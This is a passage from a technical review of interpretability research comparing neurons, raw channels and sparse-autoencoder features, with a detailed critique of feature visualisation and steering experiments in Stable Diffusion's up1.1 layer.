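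Almost none of the neurons in GoogLeNet's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made learning in the later layers difficult, and to weak interpretability tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is evidence against superposition, which predicts that a network with too few neurons will combine unrelated concepts.

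Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's concept grows related branches during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood.

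Cammarata acknowledges that these percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. With enough intermediate steps, a determined observer could connect almost any two concepts. Watching a neuron develop during training is better evidence than a connection proposed afterwards, because it can show that one response grew out of another. But this history doesn't guarantee a clear visualisation, because a neuron in an image network could gradually acquire a second response that looks unrelated to the first, and gradient ascent might mix the two.

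In a companion study, Tigges and colleagues examined the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the active experts' neurons to zero increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. They then traced which earlier neurons activated a neuron and which later ones used its output. Most neurons had a single computational role, or one that mattered far more than the others, although some were polysemantic.

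They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom resembles the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the model had to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. Replacing the real activations with these estimates recovered 73 per cent of the performance that could be recovered after removing the neuron. Using the descriptions, a model could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a text counterpart of activation maximisation, guided by a written description instead of a gradient.

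Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it contributes the name "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged only by those subjects. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

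That figure does not show whether a neuron can contribute different concepts at different times. The example is still a problem for feature visualisation, which shows only what activates a unit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons' outgoing vectors steered language models about as well as trained vectors did. A neuron can therefore be useful for steering even if the inputs that activate it seem unrelated.

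In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with dictionary features on a task where the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked the units of Llama 3.1 8B by importance, kept the top ones and set the others to their average activations. Faithfulness measures how much of the full model's preference for the correct verb remains. If that preference is 4 points in the full model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3.6 with only the top units kept, the faithfulness is 0.9.

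About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results, which is no more than the number of SAE features needed. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons used the MLP's outputs instead of its neurons. With the standard attribution method, Arora and colleagues found that they had to select about 100 times as many outputs as neurons. They suggest this is because each neuron has its own nonlinearity and the outputs don't. The experiment measures how few units a task needs and doesn't test whether each unit has one meaning.

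### What the neuron results imply for Stable Diffusion

Initial reactions to Cammarata's essay were mixed, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports three sceptical ones. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works. Potts's criticism was reasonable in October, since the essay was mostly informal, but the November measurements weaken it. Hilton's point is compatible with the measurements, because a model can have millions of individually interpretable neurons whose joint behaviour nobody understands.

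*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) gave a more specific reply. It measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. When the count included an expert that is always active, the model that Tigges and colleagues studied kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8 per cent. These results suggest that whole predictions are harder to explain, but they don't show that individual neurons have several meanings. A test of Cammarata's 90 per cent figure was still to come.

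A more important limitation for the layer up1.1 is that most of the favourable results concern neurons inside an MLP, while the layer's raw channels are a block's outputs. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in a transformer's residual stream, the running sum of the outputs of all the blocks so far, but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors expects this partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and partly because the residual stream has much more need for compression.

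If this is right, the evidence for dictionaries and the evidence for neurons are largely compatible. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream, whereas Tigges and colleagues studied neurons inside the MLPs. The output of up1.1 is more like a residual stream, because the block adds its result to its input. The output's 1280 channels have to carry what 5120 neurons in the block contribute, plus information from earlier layers. Mixed channels would therefore be unsurprising in up1.1 even if every neuron in the U-Net had a single meaning.

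The comparison with transformers isn't exact, and the 2026 evidence for neurons comes from recognition networks and language models, not from image generators. Stable Diffusion's U-Net might also resemble the original GoogLeNet more than the improved version. When Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. Applying LVO to the 5120 neurons of up1.1 would test this directly. The neurons need no extra training and would be a stronger baseline for dictionary features than the output channels are.

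### Dictionaries of untrained networks

A dictionary feature may look interpretable without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained top-k autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Most of the autoencoders kept 32 features active at a time, as in SAeUron.

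Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether highlighted words in new passages activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance in a control where each word received new random numbers every time it appeared, so the test didn't give high scores to everything. Among the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones.

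The structure may come from the data. Text contains many words that each appear rarely, and a random network may preserve enough of this structure for an autoencoder to recover it. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks often responded to one word or a few words. Features became less tied to individual words in later layers of the trained models, but not in those of the random models. The usual scores did not capture this difference between the dictionaries.

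A random network could preserve structure already in images, such as edges, colours and repeated textures. A clear picture of stripes from a dictionary feature in Stable Diffusion is therefore weak evidence that the U-Net learned a stripe detector. A useful control is to randomise the U-Net's weights, train a new dictionary on its activations and visualise the features with the same settings. Pictures of whole objects would be harder to explain as preserved image structure, unless the objects came from the steered starting images.

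Changing a feature and observing the effect on generated images gives better evidence of what it represents than the appearance of its visualisation. Cywiński and Deja made Stable Diffusion stop generating certain objects by changing a few dictionary features. An untrained U-Net can't generate those objects in the first place, so the result depends on what the model has learned. It shows that the features' decoder directions affect the image, but not that each feature's encoder responds to only one concept.

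## Raw channels against dictionary features: the experimental results

If raw channels mix concepts and a dictionary separates them, optimising a dictionary feature should give a clearer picture than optimising a channel. Szokalski and Modrzejewski made this comparison in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and reported a dramatic improvement with dictionary features. Their best pictures support this, but the experiment also changed things other than the kind of unit, and they don't report how often each kind gave a clear picture.

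### Dictionary features in recognition networks

Researchers had already optimised images for dictionary features in recognition networks. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet. For one feature in each layer, Gorton showed an optimised image and dataset examples beside the same for the most similar neuron. These were neurons in the strict sense, each with its own ReLU. The dataset examples spanned ten activation levels, because the strongest examples alone can make a unit look more consistent than it is.

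One dictionary feature responded fairly cleanly to a brightness gradient, a gradual change from light to dark. Earlier researchers had been unable to classify the neuron most involved in this feature. The dictionary divided that neuron's responses among brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrasts and more complex striped patterns. In a later layer, the dictionary split a neuron that detected boundaries with fur on one side into two features, one for boundaries in general and one for furry boundaries.

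The strongest evidence concerns curve detectors. The known curve neurons left gaps between the orientations they covered. Gorton showed the network artificial curves of many orientations and radii, and found dictionary features that responded strongly to curves in those gaps. This result doesn't depend on interpreting optimised images, because the researcher knows exactly what each test image contains.

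Gorton also examined a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties on activation. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two strengthened.

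Suppose a left-hand curve activates both the double-curve neuron and an ordinary left-curve neuron at 1. A dictionary could rebuild these activations, (1, 1), from one unit of a double-curve feature, (1, 0), and one unit of a left-curve feature, (0, 1), with a total activation of 2. A single feature in the direction (0.71, 0.71) needs an activation of only 1.41, so a heavier penalty favours the single feature. The trend therefore fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means the number of features depends partly on how heavy a penalty the researcher chooses.

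Gorton offered these results as examples and did not try to show systematically that dictionary features are clearer. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), a later paper on the same network, still listed automated interpretation and a display of all the features as next steps.

*SALVE* applied activation maximisation to a dictionary feature much nearer the output, in a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. The autoencoder took as input the 512 channel averages that feed the final classification layer. Starting from noise, the optimisation produced round shapes and then objects with the texture of golf balls. The search may have worked without a steered start partly because the encoder was linear, with no ReLU or top-k cut-off to block the gradient.

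However, the feature was the dominant one for the class "golf ball", so optimising the class output would probably have given a similar picture. *SALVE* has no optimised images of raw channels for comparison. The result shows that the method can work on a dictionary feature, but not that the dictionary was necessary.

### Raw channels 25 and 1214

Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the Stable Diffusion pictures from up1.1 by eye, alongside dataset examples and steered images, arguing that there is no accepted measure of human interpretability. Most raw channels produced pictures that were not entirely random but showed no recognisable objects matching the dataset examples. The researchers described two channels in detail.

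Channel 25 produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws, feathers and fur across its three activity peaks, at t = 61, 301 and 421. Its dataset examples were all dogs, cats or bears. Szokalski and Modrzejewski treated the channel as polysemantic because the examples were never all of one species.

This is a doubtful example of polysemanticity because the subjects are related. Dogs, cats and bears, three of the dataset's 20 objects, are all furry mammals. A channel for "furry animal" would explain the dataset examples and most of the picture, apart from the feathers. Cammarata found similarly coarse concepts in small recognition networks. The scattered parts are not conclusive either, since optimisation in pixel space often produces scattered pieces of a single object.

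Channel 1214 is a clearer failure. At t = 1 it produced butterfly shapes over unrelated backgrounds, and its dataset examples included a butterfly in a pointillist style. At its other two peaks, t = 181 and t = 401, the pictures were noise that changed with the seed. The channel might respond to several things at those time-steps, or to one thing that the optimisation failed to find. Noise fits both explanations, so the pictures alone can't show that the channel is polysemantic.

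### Dictionary features 9984 and 10331

Visualisations of dictionary feature 9984 showed delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right at every activity peak. Its dataset examples had no object or texture in common, but Szokalski and Modrzejewski saw the same diagonal arrangement in them. They consider this their most striking case because the examples vary so much that someone looking only at those would probably miss the pattern.

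That is an advantage if the interpretation is correct, but it also makes the interpretation harder to check. Someone who has just seen diagonal strokes will look for diagonals in the dataset examples, and many pictures contain one. Diagonals also appeared in the tuning experiments, as green strokes for dictionary feature 15 and as cables for feature 14. The three features might all respond to diagonals, or the procedure might tend to produce diagonals for dictionary features in general.

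Mirroring the dataset examples from left to right would help to show whether feature 9984 responds to the direction of the diagonal. A mirrored picture keeps its objects, colours and textures, but a diagonal from the top left now runs from the top right. If the feature responds to direction, its activation should be lower for the mirrored picture than for the original when both are noised in the same way. If the activation barely changes, the feature must respond to something else, or to diagonals in either direction.

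Feature 10331 produced a human figure at two of its three peaks, t = 381 and t = 621, with different seeds. The dataset examples also showed people, in various artistic styles. This interpretation is easier to check than the diagonal, because a viewer can recognise a person without being told where to look. At the third peak, t = 121, the feature produced a plain image resembling the steered start.

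Feature 10331 is unlikely to be the model's only feature for people. Cywiński and Deja used 25 dictionary features to make the model stop drawing humans, compared with three for butterflies and one for cats. Feature 10331 might respond to a particular pose, outline or position of a person, and a picture of a whole figure would look much the same in each case.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski also show roses for feature 10204, waterfall foam for feature 10538 and an inward perspective for feature 10272. The dataset examples for these features come from prompts for flowers, waterfalls and towers. The three visualisations cover an object, a texture and a composition, so the clear results aren't limited to objects named in the prompts.

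### Activations far above normal

The optimised pictures activated all three units with a stated normal level far more strongly than ordinary images do.

| Unit and time-step | Normal activation | Optimised activation | Ratio | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 25, strongest result | 3–5 | 14.3 | 2.9–4.8 | Mixed animal parts |
| Channel 1214, strongest result | 2.5–3.5 | 11.7 | 3.3–4.7 | Butterfly shapes or noise |
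| Feature 9984, t = 301 | Maximum 3–4 | 10.6 | 2.7–3.5 | Diagonal strokes |
| Feature 9984, other peaks | Maximum 3–4 | 7–8 | 1.8–2.7 | Diagonal strokes |
| Feature 10331, t = 621 | Not stated | 6.7 | – | Human figure |
| Feature 10331, t = 381 | Not stated | 3.4 | – | Human figure |
| Feature 10331, t = 121 | Not stated | 1.8 | – | Plain image |

Szokalski and Modrzejewski conclude from the high values for the raw channels that the optimisation activated them easily and found adversarial maxima of polysemantic directions. The first conclusion is sound. The second fits the noise from channel 1214, but not the fur, noses and paws from channel 25, which are what a person would connect with that channel.

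Overshooting the normal activation range can't by itself explain why the raw channels gave worse pictures, because feature 9984 reached about three times its normal maximum and still gave clear strokes. Overshooting could explain part of the difference, since the raw channels may have gone somewhat further beyond their normal range. Saving each picture when its activation first reaches the normal maximum, and again at two and three times that level, would show whether channel 25 produces a whole animal at any of those points.

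### Is the difference due to the autoencoder?

Szokalski and Modrzejewski argue that, because both versions of LVO visualise the same layer, any difference in interpretability comes from the autoencoder. But the two versions also used different regularisers, and the steering strength was ten times as high for dictionary features.

Using different settings makes sense because a single set could put one kind of unit at a disadvantage, and total variation did wash out most of the dictionary features. Szokalski and Modrzejewski also chose the two steering strengths for a similar visual effect. Their comparison is therefore a reasonable test of two complete procedures, each tuned for its own kind of unit, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the autoencoder.

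The shared settings for raw channels weren't always the best for a particular channel. In the tuning experiments, channel 25 looked best with a steering strength of 100 and no range penalty, but the final settings used 50 and included the penalty. Its case study may therefore show a worse image than LVO can produce. Szokalski and Modrzejewski didn't adjust the settings individually for features 9984 and 10331 either, so this doesn't necessarily bias the comparison against raw channels.

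The choice of examples is a more serious problem. Szokalski and Modrzejewski tuned the method on units from the first 30 channels and the first 30 dictionary features. Channel 25 belongs to that group, but they don't explain how they chose channel 1214 and features 9984 and 10331, which don't. Apart from the tuning features, all the dictionary features they present are numbered between 9984 and 10538, which suggests that they looked through a block of about 555 features and picked clear results. They say that "many" dictionary features gave clear pictures, but not how many they examined or how many failed.

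A few good pictures can't show that dictionary features are better than raw channels unless we also know the success rate for each. If 1 per cent of the 20,480 dictionary features and 1 per cent of the 1280 channels gave a clear picture, there would be about 205 such features and 13 such channels. A researcher could easily fill a page with clear pictures from the features, even though features and channels were equally likely to produce one.

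A random sample might also contain fewer recognisable objects than the chosen examples suggest. Cywiński and Deja scored how specifically the dictionary features responded to the concepts in their dataset. Nearly all the scores were close to zero, and only a few features were specific to one concept. The others could still represent compositions, textures or parts shared by many objects. Such features would count as interpretable but might be harder for a viewer to name.

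The sample in the tuning experiments is more balanced, because Szokalski and Modrzejewski chose six units of each kind the same way, by how promising their steered images looked. The pictures below come from several stages of tuning, mostly before the settings were final.

| Raw channel | Picture | Dictionary feature | Picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trees and hills | 10 | Soft reddish-magenta tones |
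| 21 | Smooth brushstrokes | 14 | Crowd-like texture, later cables |
| 22 | Wood with a cavity | 15 | Diagonal green strokes |
| 25 | Feathers and bird-like shapes | 21 | Leaf-like shapes |
| 26 | Fine feather-like texture | 23 | Patterns with no named subject |
| 30 | Flowers | 27 | Faded flowers |

The dictionary features have no obvious advantage in the table. If anything, the raw channels' pictures are easier to name. Six units of each kind are too few to establish that the two are equal, and a picture of trees correctly explains a channel only if trees also activate it in normal use. But given these results, it seems unlikely that raw channels in this layer generally produce unrecognisable pictures. The results also weaken the contrast between the case studies, since including channels 19 and 30 would have made the baseline look much better.

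### How much comes from the steered start

Feature 9984 is good evidence that the subject of a clear optimised image doesn't always come from the steered image where optimisation began. Its steered images had no consistent diagonal structure but its optimised images did, so the diagonal must have appeared during optimisation. It could have come from the feature itself or from a tendency of the procedure. The steered images for feature 10331 were mostly uniform grey-blue, so optimisation probably added the human figure as well.

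The steered images for the two raw channels were also uninformative. Channel 25's had no recognisable structure, and channel 1214's had only a generic focal point. So the dictionary features in the case studies did not do better merely because their starting images already contained the right subject. This is the best evidence in the experiment for a real difference between the units, although a starting image can help the search without containing anything a person recognises.

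The results for other features are less clear. Steering feature 27 at a strength of 1000 gave a picture that clearly showed flowers, and its optimised picture, from a weaker start, also showed flowers. This might confirm that flowers activate the feature, or the optimisation might have left much of the starting image unchanged. The plain image for feature 10331 at t = 121 shows that a run can end close to its starting point, possibly in part because the autoencoder's top-32 cut-off can block the gradient.

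Exchanging the starting images would separate these possibilities. If optimising for feature 27 turns feature 10331's grey-blue start into flowers, the flowers come from feature 27. If optimising for feature 10331 leaves the flowers in feature 27's start in place, the start has too much influence. A second control would run the same number of steps with the penalties but without the activation in the objective. Anything that appears in that run comes from the start or the penalties.

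### What the raw baseline says about neurons

Code for this type of block confirms that the raw channels aren't neurons with their own nonlinearity. In MMagic, an open-source image generation library, the block's last step adds a projection to its input, and in Hugging Face's version that projection is linear. The experiment therefore doesn't test the claims about neurons that Cammarata, Tigges and others made in 2026. Gorton's comparison did use neurons, but in a recognition network.

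Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) made a more direct comparison inside an image generator, though without optimised images. In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, they compared dictionary features with MLP neurons in FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer with 12 billion parameters. They trained a dictionary of 64,000 features, with 64 active at a time, on the residual stream halfway through the model.

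Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash received the images that most activated each unit, with the active areas painted blue, and wrote an explanation of the unit. It then judged whether other images fitted the explanation. MLP neurons generally scored lower than dictionary features, but several scored exceptionally high. On inspection, these neurons responded to connected areas of the image with a consistent meaning.

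This result counts against the idea that neurons in image generators are usually as interpretable as dictionary features. The evidence is limited because the test used only the strongest examples and a single denoising step from pure noise. Shabalin and colleagues also warn that the scoring might reward simple properties such as colour. They saw a sign of this with a second kind of dictionary, built from recorded activation vectors. It scored about as well as the autoencoder, although its features typically represented colours, textures or regions, while the autoencoder's represented more concrete things such as hats and faces.

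Such a difference could matter a great deal for feature visualisation, because an optimised picture of a hat is easier to recognise than one of a colour or a region, even if the features are equally monosemantic. Ranking units by how recognisable their pictures are would then favour units with concrete subjects.

### A fairer comparison

A fairer experiment would draw units at random, for example 100 raw channels, 100 MLP neurons and 100 dictionary features from up1.1, after excluding units that are never active. It would also include 100 random directions as a control. If random directions gave clear pictures as often as dictionary features did, the clarity would have to come from the procedure.

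A controlled comparison would run the optimisation for every unit with each set of settings, starting once from the unit's own steered image and once from an ordinary generated image shared by all units. If dictionary features were clearer in all four conditions, neither the settings nor the steering could explain their advantage. Dividing each activation by the unit's normal maximum would also make the penalties comparable across units, because a penalty of 1 cancels a tenth of an activation of 10 but half of an activation of 2.

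The raters should see the pictures in random order without knowing which kind of unit produced them. They could first write down what they see and then choose the unit's dataset examples from four sets, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The first task measures whether a picture is recognisable, and the second also identifies pictures that clearly show the wrong thing.

With 100 units of each kind, the experiment could detect a fairly large difference. If raters found 50 per cent of the dictionary features and 30 per cent of the channels clear, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 7 to 33 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of 5 points would require a much larger sample.

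At one minute per run, four runs for each of 400 units would take about 27 GPU-hours, compared with 96 for the original study. Szokalski and Modrzejewski released their code, settings and seeds, and the fine-tuned model and its dictionary are public. Even so, no independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

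## What makes a feature fire and what it does to the picture

An optimised image shows what activates a unit. In an image generator, the unit also contributes to the picture, and what it contributes can differ from what activates it.

### Causes and effects

A feature's causes are the properties of the input that activate it. In a latent diffusion model, these are properties of the noisy latent, the prompt and the time-step. The feature's effects are the changes its activity makes to the finished picture.

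Suppose a feature responds to a bright lamp on the left of a scene, and later layers use it to darken the right-hand side of objects. Its activation is 4 for a picture with a lamp and shadows. Painting out the shadows leaves the activation at 4, but painting out only the lamp reduces it to 0, so the lamp is what makes the feature fire. Removing the feature's contribution during generation makes the shadows disappear but leaves the lamp, so the feature's effect on the picture is to add shadows. An optimised image for this feature would show a lamp, while steering with it could add shadows to a scene without a lamp.

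The two sides involve different parts of the network. The gradient that optimisation follows passes through the layers before the feature. The effect of steering is

x(h + λd) − x(h)

where x is the finished picture, h the layer's activations and d the feature's decoder direction. This difference depends on the layers and time-steps after the feature. Causes and effects often agree anyway, because a denoising network has to recognise what a noisy latent contains in order to draw it more clearly. The denoising loop also connects them, since whatever the feature adds to the picture at one time-step is part of the input at the next.

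| Tool | What the researcher changes | What the researcher observes |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised image | The latent | The feature's activation |
| Dataset examples | Nothing | Pictures with a high activation |
| Steering | Adds to the feature's contribution | The finished picture |
| Ablation | Removes the feature's contribution | The finished picture |

Dataset examples are weaker evidence about what makes a feature fire than an optimised image is, because every example for the lamp feature might contain both a lamp and shadows. If the model generated the examples, the property they share could even be something the feature added to the images.

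### Changing one feature at a time in SDXL Turbo

In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) compared what makes a feature fire with what it does to the picture. They used SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. They trained sparse autoencoders with 5120 features on the updates made by four of the U-Net's attention blocks, and then changed single features in two ways.

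Activation modulation acts only where the feature is already active. If its activation at some position is S, the program changes the block's update Δ there to

Δ ← Δ + βSd

With S = 2, setting β = −1 removes the feature's contribution exactly, while β = −6 changes it from 2 to −10. Surkov and colleagues use β = −6 in the pictures they present as showing features turned off. These pictures therefore show the effect of strongly reversing a feature, which may be greater than the effect of removing it.

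The other intervention uses an empty prompt. The program switches off all the block's other features and adds the chosen one at every position. To make up for the missing features, it multiplies the feature's average activation by the number of features the autoencoder normally keeps active. The other blocks still contribute to the picture.

In the block that mainly sets the composition, what makes a feature fire agreed well with what it does to the picture. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, captioned each feature from its dataset examples without seeing any interventions. CLIP then scored how well the captions matched different pictures. The average score was 0.21 for the dataset examples and 0.19 for pictures generated from an empty prompt with an intervention on the feature, compared with 0.12 for random images and 0.25 for images generated from the captions themselves.

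In other blocks, the images that made a feature fire matched its effect on the picture less closely. In a block that adds local details, Surkov and colleagues examined the nine most active features for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo. Six had the expected effect and three did not, including one whose examples showed pavilions. In the middle block, features had clear dataset examples, such as necks or the lower right part of faces, but changing the features barely altered the picture.

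Surkov and colleagues also built RIEBench, an editing test that changes many features at once. The program generates two pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they name a bunny or a pig. It then generates the bunny again while adding features that distinguish the pig and subtracting features that distinguish the bunny. A good edit makes the picture match the pig prompt better while changing the original as little as possible.

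The test used 296 pairs in nine categories. Dictionary features gave better edits than MLP neurons in every category except deleting objects, where the object often moved elsewhere instead. The effects of these edits are further evidence for using dictionaries over neurons in an image generator. But an edit can involve 160 features, so a successful one reveals little about what any single feature does.

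### Predicting effects from causes

People who want a particular change in a picture often choose a feature by its dataset examples and hope that its effect will match. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on diffusion transformers. For each feature, they averaged the SigLIP 2 embeddings of the 64 image patches that activated it most, each from a different image. SigLIP 2 represents images and text in a shared space, so a query such as "red dress" can retrieve the feature with the closest average. Their program then adds that feature's decoder direction inside the dress.

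The benchmark covers 100 target concepts in ten contexts each, for a total of 1000 cases. On average, the retrieved feature moved the target region towards the query in every dictionary and model tested. Results improved when the program subtracted the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress", which puts more weight on the colour. The best dictionaries then achieved 78 to 86 per cent of the gain from a reference direction, which Xu and colleagues computed from the activations of a picture generated with the desired change.

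The gains are probably somewhat inflated. Xu and colleagues used the best-scoring strength for each case, and they used SigLIP 2 both to select the features and to score the results. Running random features through the same procedure would show how much of the gain comes from selection. Better retrieval also didn't consistently protect the rest of the picture. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because they chose features by what activates them, while the damage elsewhere depends on what each feature's decoder direction adds.

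A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Its encoder therefore reads at one point in the network and its decoder writes at another, which separates what makes a feature fire from what the feature does more clearly than a sparse autoencoder can. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders on 16 blocks of FLUX.1 [schnell] and traced how features influence one another. A feature's contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a weight, which can be negative. For example, an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.5 lower the later feature's score by 1.5.

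Mazur and colleagues found a feature that is most active on the word "dog" in the prompt, so its strongest examples suggest that it represents dogs. But many of its connections are negative, including some to cat features. The researchers hypothesised that the feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. They changed features while generating 12 dog scenes with three seeds each, and annotators judged the pictures without knowing which change had produced them.

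| Change during generation | Pictures with a cat |
|---|---|
| Invert the cat-suppressing feature | 0 of 36 |
| Suppress the dog features | 1 of 36 |
| Both, at lower strengths | 13 of 36 |

Inverting the feature alone never produced a cat, but it seems to matter when the dog features are also weak. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't fully isolate the feature's contribution, because the strengths differed between conditions.

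Features can also affect an object without being active on its name. For prompts with a baseball bat, Mazur and colleagues compared features active on the words "baseball bat" with features active on related words such as "glove" and "batter". Suppressing the features for the object's name replaced or removed the bat in 45.8 per cent of pictures. Suppressing the features for related words did so in only 6.3 per cent. In 87.5 per cent, the object kept its shape but was no longer recognisable as a bat.

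The effect of suppressing a feature also depends on the denoising step. Suppressing the prompt features for "cat" during the first two of four steps removed the cat in 72.2 per cent of pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never removed it.

### Steering feature 9984

Images optimised for feature 9984 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed consistent diagonals. Steered pictures lacked these and were more uniform, with grey-beige strokes, much like what the model generates without a prompt. Szokalski and Modrzejewski take this as an example of optimisation revealing something that steering misses.

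One explanation is that the feature detects diagonals but doesn't produce them. The cat-suppressing feature in FLUX shows that a feature can have a role even if steering it alone has no visible effect. A generator might, for example, use a diagonal detector to keep brushstrokes consistent with a layout that is already set. The feature's highest optimised activation was at t = 301, fairly late in generation, whereas earlier research cited by Mazur and colleagues found that diffusion models set the composition in the first steps.

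The other explanation is that the steering test was too crude to show the feature's effect. There are several reasons to suspect this:

- **Position.** The program adds the same vector at every position, which gives the model no information about where a diagonal should run. Surkov and colleagues found that adding features everywhere worked poorly in a block whose features usually act locally.
- **Strength.** At the standard setting of 500, the added vector is 500 times as long as the feature's largest recorded contribution. The result may reveal little about what the feature does at normal strength.
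- **Context.** Shabalin and colleagues found that an anime-style feature in FLUX changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". A diagonal feature might likewise need a scene with something to arrange.
- **Guidance.** Stable Diffusion normally exaggerates the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt. If steering shifts both predictions by δ, the difference doesn't change and the final prediction shifts only by δ. With a guidance weight w of 6, shifting only the prompted prediction gives 7δ. In Stable Diffusion XL, Surkov and colleagues found that a tiger-texture feature had no visible effect when they added it to both predictions, even at double strength.

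Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) also found direct evidence of trouble in the same layer. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, they used the same fine-tuned model and dictionary to remove objects from pictures. The features located objects reliably, but weak suppression left the objects in place, and strong suppression pushed the activations outside their normal range and caused severe visual artefacts. They got cleaner results by using the features only to find the object, then replacing the activations there with others from the same picture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski added a feature rather than suppressing features, but both interventions can push activations far outside their normal range.

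The second explanation is better supported. Steering was also uninformative for feature 10331, whose optimised images showed people, and for raw channels 25 and 1214. It seems more likely that the test often fails than that all four units detect something they don't help to draw. Steering does work for at least one feature in this layer, number 27, which gave a clear picture of flowers. But a blank result for one feature is little evidence of whether that feature produces diagonals.

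A better test would be to take a picture that activates feature 9984 and generate it again from the same noise with the feature's contribution removed. If the diagonal disappeared, the feature would be helping to produce it. Another test would be to add the feature at moderate strength in a horizontal band. Diagonal strokes inside the band would have to come from the feature, because the band itself contains no diagonal.

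Researchers have found similar problems in language models. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the inputs that activate a feature don't establish what it contributes to the output, and earlier studies found that steering can have the opposite of the intended effect.

### Where a feature is active

Attention layers move information between positions, so the cause of a feature's activation can lie outside the area where the feature fires. Researchers often display the activation as a heatmap over the picture and assume, sometimes wrongly, that the bright area contains the cause.

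*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) gives an example from CLIP's image encoder, a recognition network. A feature named "Despair" was most active on an empty patch of floor. The paper's method, Causal Feature Explanation, uses attribution to estimate how much each image patch contributes to a feature's activation. By this estimate, the activation came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only if a frowning face was also present.

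To check the method, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and inserted patches from the original image one at a time. Inserting the patches with the highest attribution first restored the activation faster than starting with the patches where the feature was most active. They also inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand. In the worst layer, the heatmap and the cause were in different places for about 14 per cent of features, while early layers had few such cases. Heatmaps are therefore usually a reasonable guide to the cause in this network, but less so for abstract features.

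Optimised images avoid this problem because the gradient reaches pixels beyond the chosen position. If a program maximised the "Despair" feature at the patch of floor, pills and a face could still appear elsewhere in the image. Stable Diffusion's attention blocks also mix information between positions, so heatmaps of up1.1 need the same caution, although nobody seems to have measured how often they mislead.

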